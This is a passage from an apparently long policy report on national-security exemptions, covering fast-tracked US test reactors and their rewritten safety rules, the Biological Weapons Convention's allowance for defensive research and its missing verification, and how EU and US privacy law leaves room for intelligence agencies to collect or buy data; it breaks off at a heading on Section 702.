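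A second order from the same day, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), uses defence as its justification. It requires the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028, with the Army as regulator. It also requires the Energy Secretary to start designating AI data centres as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate, if they are at Energy Department sites or operate in coordination with them. The Secretary must use every available legal authority to approve privately funded reactors on the department's land, including reactors to power AI. The designation does not itself exempt a reactor from licensing, but it treats a commercial product's power supply as a defence need, which is close to what this report calls stretching.

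The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for the pilot programme. It offered them quicker approval but no money. Investors, many of them in Silicon Valley, have put billions of dollars into the companies, according to Michigan Public (2026), and supporters hope the reactors will eventually power AI data centres.

Antares Nuclear was the first to reach criticality, on 4 June 2026, at Idaho National Laboratory. Valar Atomics followed on 18 June in Utah, the first to do so outside a national laboratory, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Valar Atomics becomes second company to have advanced unit reach criticality* (2026). Valar built its reactor in a tentlike structure, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Red, white and glowing blue*. Deployable Energy's Unity reactor started on 30 June, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X started shortly before the deadline. In August, Oklo started a fifth reactor at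 its own site in Texas, the Department of Energy announced in *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). That month the department added 13 more projects to a related scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, according to Patel's *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (2026).

These starts provide little evidence about safety so far. Garrish reports in *Reactor Pilot Program Update* that Antares ran its reactor without coolant at less than 100 watts, about the power of an old light bulb. At that level, a reactor produces hardly any heat or radioactive waste. Antares plans a version about 10,000 times as powerful for 2027, which will test the rules much more seriously.

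### What happened to the safety rules

The department rewrote its rules for these reactors in 2025 and shared them with the companies but not with the public. Brumfiel (2026) obtained more than a dozen of the new orders for the broadcaster NPR and reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that they were over 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of about two-thirds. The department had condensed seven security directives, totalling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order. It could do this legally because its internal orders, unlike federal regulations, do not require public comment.

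Page counts are a crude measure, since a shorter rule can be just as strict. But some of the changes plainly loosened the requirements:

- The old rules prohibited most discharges of radioactivity into public sewers, while the new ones say only that companies "should" avoid them.
- Companies no longer have to assign an engineer to each critical safety system.
- A worker can receive a higher dose of radiation before the department must open an accident investigation.

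The orders also dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already under the legal limit. The legal dose limits themselves have not changed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved ending ALARA in a January 2026 memo, months after officials had started removing it. *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026) noted a later press report that ALARA was still the department's standard. The confusion may be partly about timing, because a draft quoted in *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2025) said that ALARA would stay in the regulation protecting workers until the department had completed a formal rule change. By July 2026 the department had stopped using the principle, according to *Nuclear regulators want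 to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026).

The department published the orders in February, a month after Brumfiel's report. It called them an effort to modernise approvals "while maintaining safety and security standards", according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, told Brumfiel that the security order lets companies "write their own ticket". He was particularly worried because several designs use more highly enriched uranium, which thieves might want. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office under President Biden, agreed that ALARA was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly, but she objected to loosening environmental rules without public discussion.

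The review process also creates a conflict of interest. Each company has a "concierge team" of officials who are assigned to speed up its application and report directly to the Energy Secretary, whom the President told to approve at least three reactors. About a dozen NRC experts on loan have helped with the reviews, which may offset the conflict a little, but they work under the department's rules.

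Supporters argue that the old system was failing. A White House summary of the testing order, *Fact Sheet* (2025), claimed that overregulation had held back advanced reactors and let other countries take the lead. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the advocacy group ClearPath, point out that the programme beat its target, with four reactors critical by the deadline. That is good evidence that the department can approve a test reactor quickly, but nobody will know whether it can also catch a bad design until the reactors run at higher power.

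### Did risky activity move?

Hanford and Rocky Flats cannot be examples of relocation, because nuclear weapons production was always a state activity and had no civilian licensing system to leave. The start-ups, by contrast, could have sought civilian licences for their reactors from the NRC. Frontier AI is more like the reactors in this respect, because private companies build it for a civilian market, although civilian AI faces no requirement as demanding as an NRC licence.

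The reactor programme looks like a fairly clear case of relocation. The White House said it wanted to maximise the Energy Department's jurisdiction over new reactors, and at least two of the companies had clashed with the NRC. The NRC rejected Oklo's application for a different reactor in 2022, and Valar joined a lawsuit in 2025 to limit the NRC's power over small reactors. Some of these test reactors might never have existed without the faster route, so part of the activity may be new. But the government invited the companies in, so we cannot tell from this case how many would have moved if they had needed to find a loophole themselves.

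The defence exemption is only part of the explanation. The testing order relies mainly on classifying the reactors as research reactors, which Lyman considers legally dubious. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, argues that the Department of Energy labelled them test reactors to get around the NRC's authority. The government's own wording supports his argument. The department's announcement for Unity (Department of Energy, 2026) calls it a "demonstration reactor", and the administration hopes the tests will lead to commercial licences.

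The gap between the two routes is also narrowing, because the civilian rules are loosening too. Another of the May 2025 orders (White House, 2025) told the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA as well, and to raise its standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at a plant's boundary. (The overall public limit is 100, and a chest X-ray is about 10.) As the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out, the NRC proposed its changes publicly, whereas the Energy Department made its change without a public proposal. On radiation, at least, the main advantage of the civilian route may now be that outsiders can see a rule and object before it takes effect.

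Companies that want to sell electricity commercially must still get an NRC licence, so the move is supposed to be temporary. However, according to Lyman, the NRC has agreed to review much less when the Energy Department has already approved a design. In October 2026 it finalised a rule letting commercial applicants use data from Energy Department and Pentagon demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Using real test data is sensible, but if the first review missed something, a narrower second review is less likely to find it, and the weaker scrutiny could then carry over to commercial reactors near the public.

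## How did the Biological Weapons Convention's allowance for defensive work shape dangerous research?

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, has no exemption for the armed forces or national security, but it lets any government, including its military, handle dangerous microbes for defensive purposes. It has no inspectors to check whether the purpose is genuine. The Soviet Union used peaceful research as cover for an enormous weapons programme. The United States ran secret projects that some of its own officials thought violated the treaty, and after 2001 it spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefence. That money paid for useful vaccines but also helped put dangerous microbes in many more laboratories.

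### What Article I permits

The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Until then, the main agreement was the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I of the new treaty went much further and applied two tests.

Under the convention, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other ...". A government may therefore keep a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs.

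The treaty's allowance for peaceful purposes does not cover weapons or delivery equipment. It bans anything "designed" to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Enemark argues in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that "designed" means something different from "intended". A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, a country may not build a germ bomb even to learn how to defend itself against one.

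The allowance for defensive work differs from a waiver or a scope exclusion because Article I always applies, and a military laboratory has the same duties as a civilian one. But each government judges its own purpose, much as suppliers do under the AI Act's exclusion, and other countries have no routine way to check that judgment, unlike under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Purpose is also hard to judge from outside. A factory making vaccine for thousands of people may have to grow the microbe in bulk, and a weapons maker could use the same equipment. Article I doesn't mention research. In 1969 the US government decided it could study the offensive side of biological weapons as far as its defences required. Even so, the commander of the Army's main biodefence laboratory told the Senate in 1989 that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread.

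By 2004 the United States was planning a national biodefence centre that would work in those same areas. Enemark points out that the deputy director's summary of the centre's tasks would describe an offensive programme equally well. The following year, the State Department accused China in a report of keeping parts of an offensive programme, and cited published Chinese military research on similar subjects as a concern.

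### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and the next year set up an organisation, Biopreparat, to break it. Enemark writes that Biopreparat, which looked like a state pharmaceutical business that developed vaccines, was a military-funded programme for developing new types of biological weapon. Together with the army's own laboratories, it formed the largest biological weapons programme in history, and some estimates put the total workforce as high as 60,000.

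The treaty allowed peaceful work, so the Soviet government disguised military research as civilian medicine. This is the reverse of what critics of defence exemptions usually worry about, which is that civilian work will be relabelled as military.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons plant and asked for an explanation, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to visit the site. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

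Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. His team reached the city only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. They mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the same year that the military had caused the outbreak.

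Most of what outsiders learned about the rest of the programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before any foreign inspector had seen the main military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

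The allowance for defensive work made the Soviet cover story believable, and without inspections nobody could test it. But the allowance was only partly to blame. The Soviet programme plainly breached the convention, and a government prepared to lie about making weapons would probably have lied under a stricter treaty too.

Mutual suspicion may also have contributed. President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. Alibek recalls in his memoir, which Enemark quotes, that Soviet officials believed none of this and assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better. This is one man's recollection, and a convenient excuse. If it is accurate, though, inspections might have helped the United States by letting it prove that it had stopped.

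### Three secret American projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 4 September 2001) disclosed that the United States had been secretly copying the steps an enemy would take to build a biological arsenal. It described three projects.

In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that the agency feared the original was for sale and had tried and failed to buy one. In Bacchus, the Defense Department built a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts, to find out how easily someone could do this and whether the plant would be detected. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real germs.

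The third project, Jefferson, was a plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal. The Pentagon wanted to test its vaccine against the strain and had asked Russia for a sample, but none had arrived. When the story broke, the Pentagon said it had not yet made the strain and would not start until it had consulted lawyers, other agencies and Congress.

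Enemark compared each project with the wording of Article I. Jefferson was the easiest to defend, since the threat was already known and testing a vaccine is a protective purpose. Bacchus was harder to defend. Its product was harmless, but the project had all the equipment needed to make a weapon and lacked only the dangerous microbe.

Clear Vision was the hardest to justify because the ban on delivery devices makes no allowance for defence. Government lawyers disagreed about it beforehand. Some thought the tests were legal as long as nobody intended to attack anyone, while other officials said that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". James Leonard, who had led the US delegation in the treaty negotiations, said the treaty was never meant to permit delivery devices for defence, because any country could then build all the parts of a weapon and call them defensive. His reading fits the text better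 than the government's. But intelligence officials said the model lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb, so it is arguable whether it was a weapon at all.

Congress may have contributed to the confusion. When it made biological weapons a crime in 1990, it extended the treaty's exception for peaceful purposes, which covered microbes, to delivery systems as well. Enemark suspects that this looser wording led officials to believe Clear Vision was legitimate.

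The White House called the work "fully in accordance" with the treaty. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called that claim a "gross misrepresentation". A Russian official said developing a new anthrax strain would be a violation, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001).

The Pentagon said its lawyers, other agencies and Congress had all helped review the work. That is a much stronger safeguard than self-regulation by a single agency, but all of the reviewers belonged to the government whose compliance was in doubt. The treaty's members had exchanged annual declarations about their biodefence programmes since 1986, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States had not mentioned any of the three projects in its declarations.

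Other governments said little in public. One European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. Leonard expected few consequences, because marginal violations seldom become big issues unless another country has a separate reason to raise them. A week after the disclosures, the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington drew attention away from them.

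### Why the verification protocol failed

Six weeks before the disclosures, the United States had ended the main attempt to give the treaty an inspection system. Negotiators had worked since 1995 on a protocol whose main elements were declarations of relevant sites, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the chief US negotiator said that his government could not support the draft "even with changes".

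Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, made a serious technical argument that biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. A chemical weapons plant needs distinctive equipment and supplies, so countries can list the relevant plants and inspect them regularly. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

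He was also open about wanting to protect biodefence. The United States had the most extensive programme of any country in the talks and so, he said, had the most to lose. Declaring all biodefence work would pose a "truly unbearable" risk to secret information, but if some were left out, a cheat could hide weapons work in the undeclared sites. The dilemma is real, but the United States helped create it by demanding some of the protections for secret work.

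Some officials in the Bush administration said that the need to keep work like the three projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied this, but she said the protocol's main problem was its effect on biodefence. Biodefence clearly weighed heavily in the decision, whether or not anyone had these particular projects in mind.

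Supporters of the protocol wanted to make governments less sure that a violation would stay hidden, though they did not expect inspectors to catch every cheat. Leonard told Congress that month that completing the protocol would improve US security despite its flaws, according to the summary printed with Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the text. They also quoted Elisa Harris, who had coordinated the Clinton administration's policy on biological weapons and thought that administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

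The talks might have failed anyway, since some countries were holding out for an end to export controls on biotechnology, but the US announcement ensured that they did. The other delegations could not even agree on a final report because they disagreed over whether to blame the United States in it. At the review conference that winter, the Bush administration proposed mostly old ideas for voluntary national measures, according to *International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*.

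The lack of inspections also made false accusations harder to settle. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of developing biological weapons in laboratories that had received Pentagon funding. Most countries at a special meeting rejected the claim, and UN officials said they had no evidence for it, but the meeting ended without consensus, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*. Ukraine had no standing body of inspectors it could invite to check the laboratories.

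### More money, more laboratories

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Enemark reports that US biodefence spending rose from $414 million in the 2001 budget year to $7.6 billion in 2005, about 18 times as much. Some of the 2005 money was for buying vaccines and drugs in advance.

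Biodefence also stopped being mainly the job of military agencies protecting troops, as several civilian departments began funding work to protect the public. The number of high-containment laboratories, which have special barriers to keep dangerous microbes in, grew quickly. GAO found that the number registered to work with the most tightly controlled microbes at the second-highest safety level rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking how many high-containment laboratories the country had or their combined risk.

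These figures are poor evidence that existing research moved to take advantage of lighter rules. Many of the laboratories belonged to universities, hospitals and state health departments, and the government was paying for new work. But the treaty's allowance for defensive work now covered many more people and places, and an accident or theft could happen at any of them.

Some of the new work created threats that had not existed before. In 2003 a government-funded team at Saint Louis University repeated an Australian experiment that had made an animal virus more dangerous, and showed that a combination of drugs could treat infected mice. That part had a fairly clear protective purpose. The team then tried the same change on a related virus that can infect people, reportedly to see how hard it would be for a terrorist to do something similar with smallpox.

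Enemark argues that creating a new threat presumptively breaches Article I if there is no evidence that an enemy has it. Many scientists questioned whether such experiments were useful or wise. An enemy could modify a pathogen in countless ways, so a defence against one imagined version may never be needed. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, warned that researchers might wrongly assume that an enemy would solve a technical problem the way they would. They would then be developing defences against their own ideas instead of the enemy's. But a vaccine can take years to develop, so a country that waits for proof of a threat may not have one in time.

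### The anthrax letters and the Dugway shipments

The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters had come from inside the biodefence programme. In 2008 it identified Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had killed himself as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010, saying that Ivins had acted alone.

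The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011. Their committee found that the anthrax in the letters was genetically consistent with a flask Ivins controlled, but the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, including Ivins's late hours in the laboratory and his misleading statements. The committee had not assessed that evidence, so its report weakened the scientific link without clearing Ivins.

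If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history came from a defensive programme, and the government responded by expanding such programmes enormously. Inspections under the treaty would probably not have stopped the attack, because the danger was one trusted employee with legitimate access, and inspectors would have found a lawful vaccine laboratory.

The second case was an accident, which came to light in May 2015 when a private laboratory in Maryland found that a supposedly dead anthrax sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, was alive. The Pentagon then discovered that Dugway had been sending out live samples for about a decade. By July it had counted 86 recipient laboratories in 20 states, Washington DC and seven other countries. The total later rose to nearly 200 as investigators traced samples that recipients had passed on. Nobody is known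 to have fallen ill. An Army investigation criticised complacent leadership at Dugway and gaps in the science of reliably killing the bacteria.

Dugway had no military exemption from the federal rules on dangerous microbes, but those rules did not apply to dead samples. Once staff had wrongly recorded a sample as dead, they could ship it with far fewer precautions. The problem was not limited to the military. The year before, a civilian laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta had made a similar mistake and possibly exposed dozens of CDC staff to live anthrax, although Dugway's problem went unnoticed for much longer.

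The CDC also enforces these rules, including against the Army. In 2019 it suspended work with the most dangerous microbes at Fort Detrick over problems that included wastewater treatment. The nuclear weapons plants never had an outside safety regulator that could suspend their work. So biodefence gets some independent supervision of ordinary laboratory safety, and the main gap is in independent checks on its purpose.

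### What defensive work achieved

Most biodefence is harmless and useful. Enemark, who criticises the riskier projects, calls most of the field "purely defensive and clearly benign", including detectors, protective equipment, training for emergency workers and disease surveillance. Computer simulations of a smallpox attack, for example, helped officials compare vaccinating everyone with vaccinating only those most at risk.

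Biodefence spending has also helped against natural outbreaks. The United States paid for much of the development of a safer smallpox vaccine to prepare for bioterrorism, and health workers gave more than a million doses of it during the 2022 mpox outbreak. US defence agencies also helped fund the first approved Ebola vaccine, which began as Canadian government research. By 2014, almost nine-tenths of the US government's proposed $6.7 billion civilian biodefence budget was for programmes that also had other uses, such as preparing for natural epidemics.

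It is harder to say whether biodefence has prevented an attack. Good vaccines should make germ weapons less attractive, and few countries seem to have built such weapons, but there are other possible explanations, including the treaty itself. Defences can also look threatening, because a country that vaccinates its soldiers against an unusual germ could be planning to use it. US officials had that worry about Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

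This evidence supports the allowance for defensive work in general, but offers little support for the most dangerous projects. Nobody had to build a bomb or invent a new pathogen to develop the mpox and Ebola vaccines. Tucker proposed that the US president publicly renounce making microbes more dangerous just to assess a possible threat, while keeping the rest of biodefence. Governments could also address the argument for secrecy by describing their defensive programmes in general terms and withholding only the technical details, rather than hiding whole projects.

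### Where the verification talks stand

Verification returned to the treaty's agenda in 2022, when its members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), allowed it to consider measures "including possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus, so any country can block the result.

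In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged other countries to use the political opening and worry less about the details.

The US gave few details of the idea, and its delegation submitted no working paper on it, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). At an event in Geneva that December, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help countries complete their annual declarations and could flag worrying research. He said it might "possibly" support verification one day, but he didn't mention AI when he discussed verification at the end of his remarks. These tools could be useful, but software cannot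 get inspectors into a closed laboratory, and AI that analyses declarations would have missed Clear Vision because nobody declared it.

More members are submitting annual declarations. CBW Events (2025) reports that they had submitted 117 for 2025, the sixth record year in a row. That is still under two-thirds of the membership, and nobody checks whether the declarations are complete.

The working group made some progress on verification in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the US delegation questioned the phrase "legally-binding", while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every member. On the last day, delegates agreed on topics for a proposed new group on compliance and verification. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch diplomat who brokered the text explained that the topics follow Article I, starting with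 prohibited activities, then microbes and toxins, including quantities, and then equipment and means of delivery. The new group would therefore have to discuss how to check both the purpose test and the ban on delivery devices.

By the end of August, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some of the hardest disputes remained unresolved. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described continuing disagreement over export controls on biological materials and technology, a subject that had also divided negotiators in 2001. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode if the last session failed.

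That session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if the delegates agree on everything, their report will still go to a review conference in 2027, and the new group would then have to start negotiating what verification should involve.

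## What does data protection law leave to the security services, and how did surveillance adapt?

EU data protection law does not cover what security services do by themselves, but it does cover the companies that governments order to help them. Since the EU's top court made this distinction in 2020, some governments have kept collecting much the same data, with more justification and review. The United States has no general data protection law, so its agencies can buy information that they might otherwise need a warrant to get.

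Surveillance can harm people's rights by exposing their private lives, putting innocent people under suspicion or making people afraid to speak freely, and it can affect millions at once. These harms are serious, but they are not physical catastrophes like a reactor accident or an escaped pathogen. The surveillance case is therefore useful evidence of how security agencies respond to legal limits, but poor evidence of how much physical danger an exemption allows.

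### The EU exemption

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes organisations justify collecting personal data, keep it secure and let people see the data held about them. Article 2(2) excludes any activity that "falls outside the scope of Union law". The preamble gives national security as an example, though the article itself doesn't mention it. Governments also rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. Article 2(2) of the GDPR also excludes member states' work under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

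Article 23 is narrower. It lets national or EU law restrict particular rights to protect national security, defence and other public interests, while the rest of the GDPR still applies. For example, a country may exempt a phone company from telling a customer that the security service has asked for their records. The company must still have a legal basis for handling the records and keep them secure. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate.

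These two provisions make sense together only if the GDPR covers some national security work. If Article 2(2) excluded all of it, listing national security in Article 23 would serve no purpose.

### Where the Court drew the line

In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued two judgments about location data and traffic data, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. *Privacy International* concerned the UK, where the security services had secretly ordered phone and internet companies to hand over this data in bulk. The British government admitted the practice only in 2015. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store such data in case the authorities wanted it later.

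The governments argued that national security put these measures outside EU law, and thirteen states intervened to support them, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The CJEU rejected the argument because a law requiring companies to store or forward data regulates how those companies handle it. That brings the law under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. If a state intercepts communications directly, without imposing duties on companies, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply.

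The Court then barred governments from making companies forward everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. It allowed a government to make companies store everyone's data for a limited time if the country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. A court or other independent body must be able to review the order.

The Court also defined national security as protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. The definition is less restrictive than it sounds. Verfassungsblog points out that EU law defines ordinary public security in similar terms and already regulates some work on terrorism and cyberattacks.

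### One set of phone records, three ways to get it

Suppose a security service wants a month of traffic data from one phone network.

If a security service taps a cable with its own equipment, EU data protection law does not apply. The service needs whatever authority national law requires, and anyone who objects has to rely on the national constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. But if the service makes a phone company install the tap or filter the data, the company is processing data under a legal duty, so EU law probably applies.

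If the agency orders the company to hand over the records, the ePrivacy Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both apply. A standing demand for everybody's data would be unlawful after *Privacy International*, but a request about particular suspects can be lawful if national law sets clear limits and safeguards.

Buying the records is harder to classify. The phone company could rarely sell them lawfully, because the ePrivacy Directive makes it erase or anonymise traffic data it no longer needs, with exceptions for billing and some uses that customers agree to. An agency is more likely to buy similar information from apps and advertising firms, which have to follow the GDPR when they sell it. The agency imposes no duty on anyone by buying data, which suggests that EU law doesn't cover its own handling of that data. Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog for a broader reading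 of the case law, in which EU law still applies if private companies originally collected the data. The 2020 judgments concerned compulsion rather than sales, so they don't settle this.

A government that finds EU law inconvenient therefore has a reason to tap or buy data instead of ordering companies to provide it.

### What European governments did next

In April 2021 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted that the government could not require blanket data storage indefinitely, but found that the terrorist threat justified it for the time being. That October the prime minister ordered companies to store the data for a year, citing a serious current threat, and the government has since renewed the order. Companies still store much the same data, but the government must now keep justifying the requirement.

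Belgium changed its law more. Its Constitutional Court struck down the old data storage law in 2021, and a 2022 replacement targets places with high crime rates and sensitive sites such as airports. Critics objected that the crime thresholds were low enough for the law to cover most of the country.

The Court of Justice has also resisted extending the national security justification to criminal investigations. France's Conseil d'État had let investigators of serious crime use data that companies were storing because of the national security threat. In an Irish murder case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow this.

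Governments also tried to change the law. In 2021 they wanted the proposed ePrivacy Regulation to include an exception covering private companies as well as public bodies, according to Verfassungsblog. The European Commission later dropped the proposed regulation, but the AI Act includes an exception with almost the same wording.

It is much harder to find out whether European agencies switched to taps or purchases, because they do both in secret. The think tank interface surveyed intelligence overseers in eleven democracies about purchased data. It reported that European parliaments were "only beginning to grapple" with intelligence drawn from advertising data. It also warned that buying data could backfire, because hostile governments may exploit agencies' dependence on private firms and huge datasets.

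### Britain's lighter rules for some datasets

The UK left the Court's jurisdiction when the Brexit transition ended in December 2020, soon after it lost *Privacy International*. Its Data Protection Act 2018 does apply a version of data protection law to the intelligence agencies, with duties such as keeping data secure, but the agencies can claim an exemption where national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate confirming the exemption, and people affected can challenge the certificate in a tribunal.

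Britain also has special rules for bulk personal datasets, which mostly contain information about people of no interest to the agencies. To keep and search one, an agency normally needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge.

A 2024 amendment created an easier route for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The agency's own head can authorise these datasets. A judicial commissioner must still approve, but can approve a whole category in advance, and the agency can then add datasets of that kind without asking again. The agency must consider factors such as whether people made the data public themselves and how widely known it is.

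There is a reasonable case for this, since a warrant signed by a minister is a heavy requirement for something like a public company register. The risk is that an agency can combine such datasets and learn far more than people expected when they published each piece of information.

### How American agencies buy data

The closest US equivalent to the GDPR for federal agencies is the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits the records they keep on citizens and permanent residents. The CIA and agencies whose main job is criminal law enforcement can exempt any of their record systems from most of the Act by publishing a rule. Any agency can exempt classified records from a shorter list of duties. But even the CIA may not record how people exercise their right to free speech, unless a statute or the person concerned permits it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity.

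The government's ability to buy personal data mostly depends on a gap in other laws. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to obtain a suspect's past location from a phone company. The case involved 127 days of data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Federal law also generally stops phone companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop them from passing many records to other businesses. A data broker can then sell the information to the government.

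The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* applied to data it bought. It had searched purchased location data from Americans' phones five times in two and a half years. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) argues that agencies are using purchases to get around two Supreme Court rulings, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* (June 2026). She warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans.

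The best official account of agencies' data purchases is a January 2022 report by a panel of experts advising the Director of National Intelligence, which the government declassified in June 2023. The panel found that agencies were buying more and more data without knowing how much they had, what kinds they had or how they used it, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023). The Washington Times (2023) quotes its finding that information as sensitive as what agencies now buy was once available "only through targeted (and predicated) collection", meaning collection aimed at a particular person for a stated reason. CBS News reported the panel's warning that, even with proper controls, these purchases could increase the government's ability to see into private lives "to levels that may exceed our constitutional traditions".

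This is good evidence that agencies now buy information they once needed a specific reason to collect, especially because it comes from the intelligence community's own advisers. It is weaker evidence that *Carpenter* caused the change, because the market in phone data was growing quickly anyway and some agencies had started buying before the ruling.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responded with self-regulation. In May 2024 it published common standards for buying and handling commercial data, with special rules for sensitive data and a requirement to catalogue purchases, according to Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. The standards do not require a warrant. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data which seems harmless alone can raise serious privacy concerns once agencies combine and analyse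 it with better tools. The next year, The Intercept (2025) reported on a planned platform for intelligence agencies to buy personal data. A spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the platform would sell access to data on US citizens or how it would use AI.

In September 2026 ODNI published its first report on the data that intelligence agencies buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes it as short but says it includes new statistics on sensitive data and some of the spending. Sherman wants Congress to require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement, which is now less open about its purchases than the intelligence agencies are.

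Law enforcement agencies also buy data, so a national security exemption cannot be the main explanation for the practice. The FBI's director told lawmakers in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial data and uses it in its operations, according to FedScoop's *data acquisition*. Political pressure sometimes limits surveillance that the law does not address. The federal firearms agency cancelled a contract for warrantless phone tracking in June after lawmakers objected, according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026).

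### Section 702 after its expiry

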